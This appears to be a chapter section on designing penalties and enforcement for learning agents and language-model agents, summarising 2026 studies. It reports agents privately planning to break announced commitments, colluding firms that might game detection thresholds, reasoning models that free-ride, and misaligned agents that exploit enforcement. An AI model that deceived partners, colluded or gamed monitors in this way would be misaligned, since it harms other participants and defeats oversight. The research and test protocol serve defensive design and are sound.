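Agents can also learn what to punish by watching what others punish. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), each agent trains a classifier on a public record of punishments to predict whether the group would disapprove of behavior the agent observes. The agent receives a small internal reward for punishing when the classifier predicts disapproval and a larger internal penalty for punishing when it does not.

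They tried this in a berry-growing game where each colour grows faster the more common it is. Half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green. Groups with the classifier were better at settling on one colour and earned more. But the method amplifies whatever pattern appears first, and some groups settled on blue, which nobody preferred.

The researchers also had to stop training the classifiers partway through. When the classifiers kept learning, the group's earnings in a Cleanup variant rose sharply and then collapsed. One possible reason is that once punishment has eliminated an offence, the classifier gets no new examples of it and stops classifying it as an offence. This problem could affect any enforcer that keeps retraining its detector on recent data, so old cases should stay in the training set.

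In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (2020), Köster and colleagues report that rules against harmless acts can help agents learn stable enforcement. A designer would have to weigh that benefit against the drawbacks of punishing harmless acts.

In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) added reputations to Harvest by training ten agents that form opinions of those they see. An agent loses standing by taking one of the last two apples in view or by shooting an agent in good standing, and gains it by leaving one of those apples. Without reputations, the average return peaked at about 67 and fell to about 50 as the agents depleted the apples. With reputations, it exceeded 110. The agents also shot one another less, so this improvement, unlike the one in 2017, did not come from exclusion.

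When opinions spread to the whole population, returns were highest but less equal, possibly because everyone could single out an agent with a bad reputation. Sharing opinions only with nearby agents kept most of the gain without that inequality. A designer can apply these results only in part, because outside participants may not care about their standing or pass on honest opinions. The simulated agents always pass on honest opinions, and they care about their standing because the training adds it to their reward.

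### How tuning goes wrong

A penalty tuned on simulated learners can fail with other participants. Yang and colleagues' method worked when all the agents used it but exploited an ordinary learner. To check for this, the designer can freeze the finished scheme and train new participants against it, using other learning methods, other levels of patience and rescaled payoffs. One participant should be trained only to beat the scheme. If compliance drops, the penalty was too closely fitted to the original learners. Such tests matter in practice because Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that misaligned language-model agents exploit simple enforcement mechanisms without being told to. The test should also run for a long time, because language-model agents in a Cleanup variant drifted towards free-riding over repeated trials in *OpenSocialJax* (2026).

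Participants may also adapt to the form of the penalty. *Non-exchangeable evolutionary and mean field games and their applications* (2025) models a commons with a lump-sum fine for anyone who takes at least a set amount. A small fine hardly changed behaviour, and a large one made users cluster around the threshold. Average use may then look acceptable even though nearly everyone takes as much as the rule allows, so the designer should look at the whole distribution of use.

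Heavy fines can teach participants to avoid the resource altogether. Suppose the five participants in the running example are beginners who choose at random between keeping to the quota and overusing. Each earns 8 a round on average before fines, and the usual alarm flags each of them 32.5% of the time. A fine of 25 then costs each beginner an average of 8.1 a round, so one who tries staying away and earns nothing will do better, even though a participant who had learned to comply would lose only 1.25 a round. A fine up to about three times the minimum of 7.3 still leaves beginners with a profit. Total use far below the sum of the quotas can reveal this failure, but the number of violations cannot, since agents that take nothing never break the rule.

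Rewarding the act of punishment can have the same effect. Tang and colleagues tested a norm-learning method of the kind described above in a game where two agents collect coins and each can take the other's. Neither agent learned to collect coins, and both learned to punish every action because punishing earned them the internal reward. Another method that rewards agents for punishing scored below plain learners in three of the study's games. Tang and colleagues were comparing these methods with their own, so an independent test would be useful.

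A planner that counts fines as income has a similar flaw. In the two-participant example, a fine of just under 4 leaves overuse slightly profitable, so both participants overuse in every round. The planner collects nearly 8 a round, and each participant keeps only a little over 2. A fine that deterred them would bring in nothing. Steady income from fines alongside steady overuse is the sign of this problem. Baumann and colleagues' planner avoids it because its objective is the participants' total payoff before fines. A planner that counts the fines it collects should also count them as losses to the participants, so that the two cancel.

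## How language-model agents respond to rules and penalties

Simulated learners discover the effect of a penalty by incurring it over thousands of games. A language-model agent usually reads about the penalty in its prompt, and it starts with habits from training that the designer did not choose. Only experiments can show whether a fine that is large enough in theory deters such an agent. Nearly all of these experiments date from 2026, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

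### Cheating without penalties

In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi and colleagues recorded what agents do when nobody punishes them. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each, including the lake and restaurant games described earlier. Before announcing an action, each agent also wrote a private plan. The share of broken announcements depended on both the model and the game:

| Model | Game with the fewest broken announcements | Game with the most |
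|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Joint effort, 0% | Volunteering, 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Joint effort, 15.3% | Restaurant, 96.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Lake, 10.2% | Crowded bar, 98.6% |

In the joint-effort game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. In the volunteering game, one agent must bear a cost or everyone loses. In the bar game, going to the bar is worthwhile only if fewer than half the group go. Where agents broke their word most often, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in their private plans.

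Cheating also fell without any penalty. In a game where agents contribute to a shared pool, GPT and Claude agents broke 97% to 100% of their announcements in the first round. GPT's rate had fallen to 1% by the ninth round and Claude's to 8% by the tenth. A designer who had introduced a fine after the first round could have mistaken this decline for an effect of the fine.

Agents sometimes announced their choices honestly without cooperating. When GPT and Claude agents shared a restaurant table in groups of five, about 90% of them at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they all truthfully announced the expensive dish. Each kept earning 2 a round, but would have earned 3 if all five had ordered the cheap dish.

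A lone Llama agent grouped with four Claude agents earned 0.02 a round while they averaged 2.62, and with four GPT agents it earned 0.82 while they averaged 2.37. Llama agents behaved as if the others' announcements were commitments, but the others did not treat them as binding. The Llama agent did even worse when it spoke last. A scheme tested on five copies of one model could therefore work quite differently in a mixed group.

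### Penalties that a program applies

The best evidence that penalties can work on these agents comes from simulated markets. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two agents run competing firms that each chose how much of two products to make. Agents tend to divide this market, with each firm specialising in one product. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of the same model and three of different models. The researchers ran 90 markets with no rules, 90 with a ban on collusion in the prompt, and 90 with a program that enforced penalties.

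The program looked for signs of collusion, such as concentrated market shares and specialised production, and opened a case when they crossed fixed thresholds. A firm first received a public warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of 200 dollars. As a last resort, the program removed the firm from the market for several rounds. After two rounds in which the market looked competitive again, a firm earned a credit it could use to reduce a fine.

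| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Markets with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Enforcement lowered the score in all six pairings. The written ban made no reliable difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents scored higher with it (3.6) than with no rules (2.9). The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and nine of the 90 markets had no sanctions.

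Two features of the experiment make the result less certain. The detector and the collusion score both rely on concentration and specialisation, so firms that learned to stay just under the thresholds would also get lower collusion scores. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game the thresholds. The notices also told both firms every round where they stood and how to recover good standing, so this advice may account for part of the result. The paper's condition for deterrence is that the chance of enforcement times the expected loss must exceed the gain from colluding. Unlike the (p − q)P condition for a fine, it leaves out false alarms, so a designer who uses the ladder still has to measure how often it punishes firms that aren't colluding.

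*CoopEval* (April 2026) compared several ways of sustaining cooperation in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. Each received an instruction to maximise its own points. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, the average scores across all combinations of models were:

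| Scheme | Average score |
|---|---|
| One round, no scheme | 0.07 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| New partner each round, with the partner's recent record | 0.32 |
| The same, with the records of earlier partners too | 0.23 |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 0.70 |
| A contract that ties payments to actions | 0.80 |

The contracts, like those the learning agents signed in Harvest, act as fines agreed in advance. A mediator cooperates on a player's behalf on terms that depend on who else has delegated, so no player has to punish anyone. In theory, every scheme can sustain cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium except the simpler reputation record, which can sustain it only in a weaker sense. The differences in results therefore reflect how well the agents used the schemes. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator. The researchers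 also simulated users switching to whichever models earned more. Repetition, mediation and contracts then all scored at least 0.99, because models that defected lost users.

The results for repeated play were roughly consistent with the theory of trigger strategies. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection 1 and defecting against a cooperator 3. The critical δ, the lowest chance of another round at which trigger strategies can sustain cooperation, is therefore (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5. *CoopEval* tested chances of 70%, 80% and 90%, all above that level, and cooperation hardly changed.

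Agents did not respond to reputation as theory predicts. They cooperated more when the game was less likely to continue, although they then had less to lose from a bad record. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so a good record brought no reward. However, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a competitive resource game, resources were depleted more slowly when agents had a memory of whether their neighbours had kept to their declarations. It also reports that agents lied without permission to do so. Designers should test a reputation system with the intended agents before relying on it.

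*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) reports results similar to those of *CoopEval*, from a simulated marketplace. In it, 18 agents built on DeepSeek-V3 traded goods for 200 rounds. Each could produce only one good, needed two others, and could accept a trade without delivering its side. The researchers compared eight conditions with increasing numbers of scripted cheats, and mediation performed best. The other conditions included one in which agents could pay to sanction cheats and one with a court that heard complaints. The researchers then wrote six successive versions of an attacking prompt for language-model cheats, and the strongest cut the honest agents' payoff by 13.3% without stopping trade.

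### Penalties that agents impose on one another

Punishment by fellow participants, which raised contributions among students in many cities, has done much worse with small language models. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft from June, used the contribution game from the 16-city study with six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5. Among people, the option to punish raised the average final-round contribution from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Among the agents, it lowered it at every size:

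| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Who received more punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | No clear pattern |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | High contributors |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | No clear pattern |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | High contributors |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | High contributors |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | Low contributors |

Three of the models punished the agents that contributed most. Revenge does not seem to explain this, because agents that had been punished were not noticeably more likely to punish in the next round, and the 1.5 and 14 billion parameter models already targeted high contributors in the first round. Calling the penalty a "fee", "deduction" or "points" instead of "punishment" had no consistent effect. Contributing less is the sensible response when contributing attracts penalties, so the fall in contributions for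 these three models matches the theory.

The largest model's results are harder to explain, because it punished the right agents and contributions still did not rise. Each extra token an agent contributed reduced the punishment it received by 0.25. If that figure counts punishment points, each of which took three tokens from its target, contributing the extra token saved the agent 0.75 tokens in penalties, more than the 0.6 tokens it lost by contributing.

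One possible reason is that the agents, unlike the students, may have decided how much to give without knowing that a penalty would follow. The contribution prompts that Teo reproduces explain the pool and list past contributions and earnings but never mention punishment. The program that read the agents' answers also recorded an unreadable punishment decision as zero, so the agents may have punished more than the data show. Teo calls for replication of the finding about whom the agents punished.

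Stronger reasoning has not reliably made agents more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) studied a contribution game with an institution for costly sanctions. Ng and Shen report that conventional models in that study contributed 69% to 94% of what they could, while reasoning models from OpenAI's o1 and o3 series contributed 27% to 63% and reasoned explicitly towards free-riding. The newer models in *CoopEval* defected in one-round games with or without reasoning, which suggests that the difference is no longer so clear.

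Agents may be better at cutting ties with cheaters than at fining them. Ng and Shen also cite a 2025 experiment by Fu and colleagues in which cooperation in a contribution game rose from 19% to 85% once agents had reputations and could cut their links to defectors. Cutting a link protects the agent that cuts it, which avoids much of the second-order free-rider problem.

### A sanctioned offender and a dishonest host

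Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested sanctions in a more open setting. Ten agents lived in a simulated town, where they could work, talk, vote and commit offences such as stealing or intimidating one another. All ten ran on one Grok model. The researchers designed the record-keeping system they tested, but they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run. Their results on sanctions are informative partly because they are unfavourable to that system.

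In one study, a victim or witness could report an offence from anywhere in town. Witness evidence proved 42% of reports, and a signed record of every action proved 92%. Neither kind of evidence deterred the main offender, an agent called Anchor, which committed 86% of the offences and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Sanctioned agents typically reoffended after one hour of game time. Most of the sanctions with no later offence came in the last two hours of a run, when agents had little time left to reoffend.

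The other nine agents committed 11 offences with the signed record and 28 with witness evidence. The signed record may have deterred them, but the prompts also differed. Agents with the signed record read that "a reported crime is always proven", while the others read only that it might be. The total number of offences was lower with the signed record in four of five pairs of runs. If the record made no difference, it would still have the lower total in at least four of five pairs 19% of the time.

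The main weakness in enforcement was that agents reported only about a third of the offences. Offenders then committed 32 offences against agents that had reported them. In an earlier study, where agents had to walk to the police station to make a report, they reported 54 of 527 offences. In both studies, a detection rate based only on the quality of the evidence would have been far too high.

Another experiment divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them run the platform. When that organisation cheated, it let its own agents break the rules, deleted the evidence and upheld none of the 42 complaints against them. It also filed 55 false reports against innocent agents of the other organisations and convicted the accused every time. The researchers had scripted this cheating, so it shows what a dishonest enforcer could do, not what a model would choose. The agents' response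 was unscripted. They kept filing complaints that never succeeded, and none of them proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation.

When every organisation except the accused's own had to confirm a report, none of the same 55 succeeded. This follows from the rule, because an honest organisation could always veto a report, but it would not hold if the checking organisations worked together.

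### Agents that write their own penalties

A designer can let agents write their own rules instead of imposing penalties on them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a fishery game called GovSim-SelfGovern, in which five agents write rules as short computer programs. These rules can cap catches, fine excessive fishing, move money or remove a member. A checker tests each proposal on a copy of the game, the agents vote, and a rule that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round. The September study used eight models from the Claude, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 and Mistral families, with 40 runs in each condition.

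When there was enough fish for everyone, no one starved during the 12 rounds in 75% of runs with self-government and 52.5% of runs without it. The difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the six comparisons Rehm made. Under scarcity, the right to make rules hardly helped. In the harshest version, 2.5% of self-governed groups avoided starvation, and none of the ungoverned groups did.

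The agents proposed severe measures but rarely passed them. Proposals whose preview named the member to be removed made up 17% of the total, and 1.6% of them passed, compared with 35% of proposals for catch limits. Rehm then varied only when one removal rule would take effect. Voters approved it 8% of the time when the removal was immediate and the preview named the member, and 55% of the time when the removal lay in the future and nobody had yet been singled out. Voters understood the delayed version, since two-thirds of their written reasons mentioned the removal.

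These removals were mostly meant to leave fewer members to feed, so the result applies to cheats only by analogy. Still, it suggests that a group that has to vote on each named offender may leave nearly all of them unpunished. The agents can instead vote on a schedule of penalties before anyone offends and have a program apply it. Procedure also affected their votes. Approval for removing another member fell by 28 percentage points when voters were told that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, but by only 10 when they were told that the removed member would die. The rule they were voting on included none of those three safeguards.

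### Why a penalty can fail

A plausible explanation for Teo's results is that the agents did not know about the penalty or had lost track of it. The firms in the collusion experiment, by contrast, read their status and the consequences every round, and they responded. Ignorance does not explain Anchor's behavior, because its prompt described the enforcement. In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict rather than as a loss.

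Anchor had a reason to see it that way, because its profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict" and mentioned physical confrontations. Prompts can quickly change an agent's goals. In Rehm's fishery, a sentence about duty to the community led agents to accept their own removal 91% of the time under severe scarcity, while a sentence about self-interest reduced this to 2.5%. A fine deters an agent only if the agent's instructions make it value what the fine takes away. The agents in *CoopEval* and in the market experiments were instructed to maximise points or profit, and schemes that changed those amounts worked.

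The penalty may also have been too small. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an offender gained 80 units of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. With a third of offences reported, the expected loss was about 69 with the signed record and 34 with witnesses, so the formula predicts that the penalty would fail in both cases. To cancel the gain, the penalty would have had to be about 240 with the signed record and 500 with witnesses. Influence may also have mattered little to these agents, because switching off its effects in an earlier study did not clearly change how often they offended.

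The experiment cannot separate the effect of Anchor's role from that of the small penalty, because both encouraged it to offend. Comparing studies does not separate them either, because the models, games, penalties and prompts all differ. Of the three explanations, a designer can easily rule out ignorance and a small penalty by improving the prompt and raising the fine. The role is the hardest to rule out, because a designer who allows other people's agents into the scheme cannot read their instructions.

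### A test protocol

The following procedure tests a scheme on the agents that will use it. The numbers come from the running example, which has quotas of 20 units, overuse of 30 and a minimum fine of 7.3.

1. Check that the agents know the rule. State the penalty in every prompt, along with any penalty the agent has already paid and the reason for it. Before the first round, ask each agent what would happen if it took 30 units, and correct the prompt if the answers are wrong.
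2. Measure an honest baseline. Run the monitoring on scripted participants that always keep to their quotas, so that every alarm is false. If 300 independent checks produce no alarm, the false-alarm rate is very probably below 1%. Then run the real agents without penalties for as many rounds as the test will last, because cheating can rise or fall on its own.
3. Plant cheaters. Script one participant to take 30 units in randomly chosen rounds and another to take 22, and count how often the scheme catches each. Add a language-model agent with instructions to earn as much as possible and another whose role rewards conflict. Fines should restrain the first of these agents, but the scheme may need suspension or a hard limit on use to contain the second.
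4. Vary the fine. Try 3.6, 7.3, 15 and 30. If cheating falls as the fine passes the minimum, the agents are responding to payoffs. If it stays the same at every level, larger fines are unlikely to help and will only cost innocent participants more.
5. Separate the notice from the penalty. Give one set of groups the warnings and advice without any fine, and tell them so. If they behave as well as the fined groups, the messages are doing the work, and the designer should check whether the effect lasts once agents learn that nothing follows.
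6. Repeat each condition with different random seeds. Detecting a fall from half of all runs with serious cheating to a quarter takes about 58 runs per condition, for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. A fall as large as the one in the collusion experiment takes about 15. Three to five runs are enough only to find faults in the set-up.
7. Mix the models. Include groups with one agent of each model among four of another, and vary the order in which they speak. Record each agent's payoff, because the group average can hide a victim like the lone Llama agent.
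8. Test false accusations. Have a planted agent report an innocent participant, first alone and then with an accomplice, and have whoever runs the platform do the same. Count the convictions and check whether the wrongly accused can get them reversed. Watch for attacks on honest reporters and for any drop in reports.
9. Test the ending if the real scheme has a known last round. Teo's largest Qwen model almost always kept contributing in a round that the prompt called final, whereas larger models in a 2026 benchmark that he cites stopped cooperating there.

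The main measures should be total payoff, total use and the number of innocent participants punished. Counting broken announcements is a poor substitute, since agents in the restaurant game sometimes cooperated while lying and sometimes overspent while telling the truth. The designer should set the pass marks before seeing any results and repeat the test whenever a participant changes its model or instructions.
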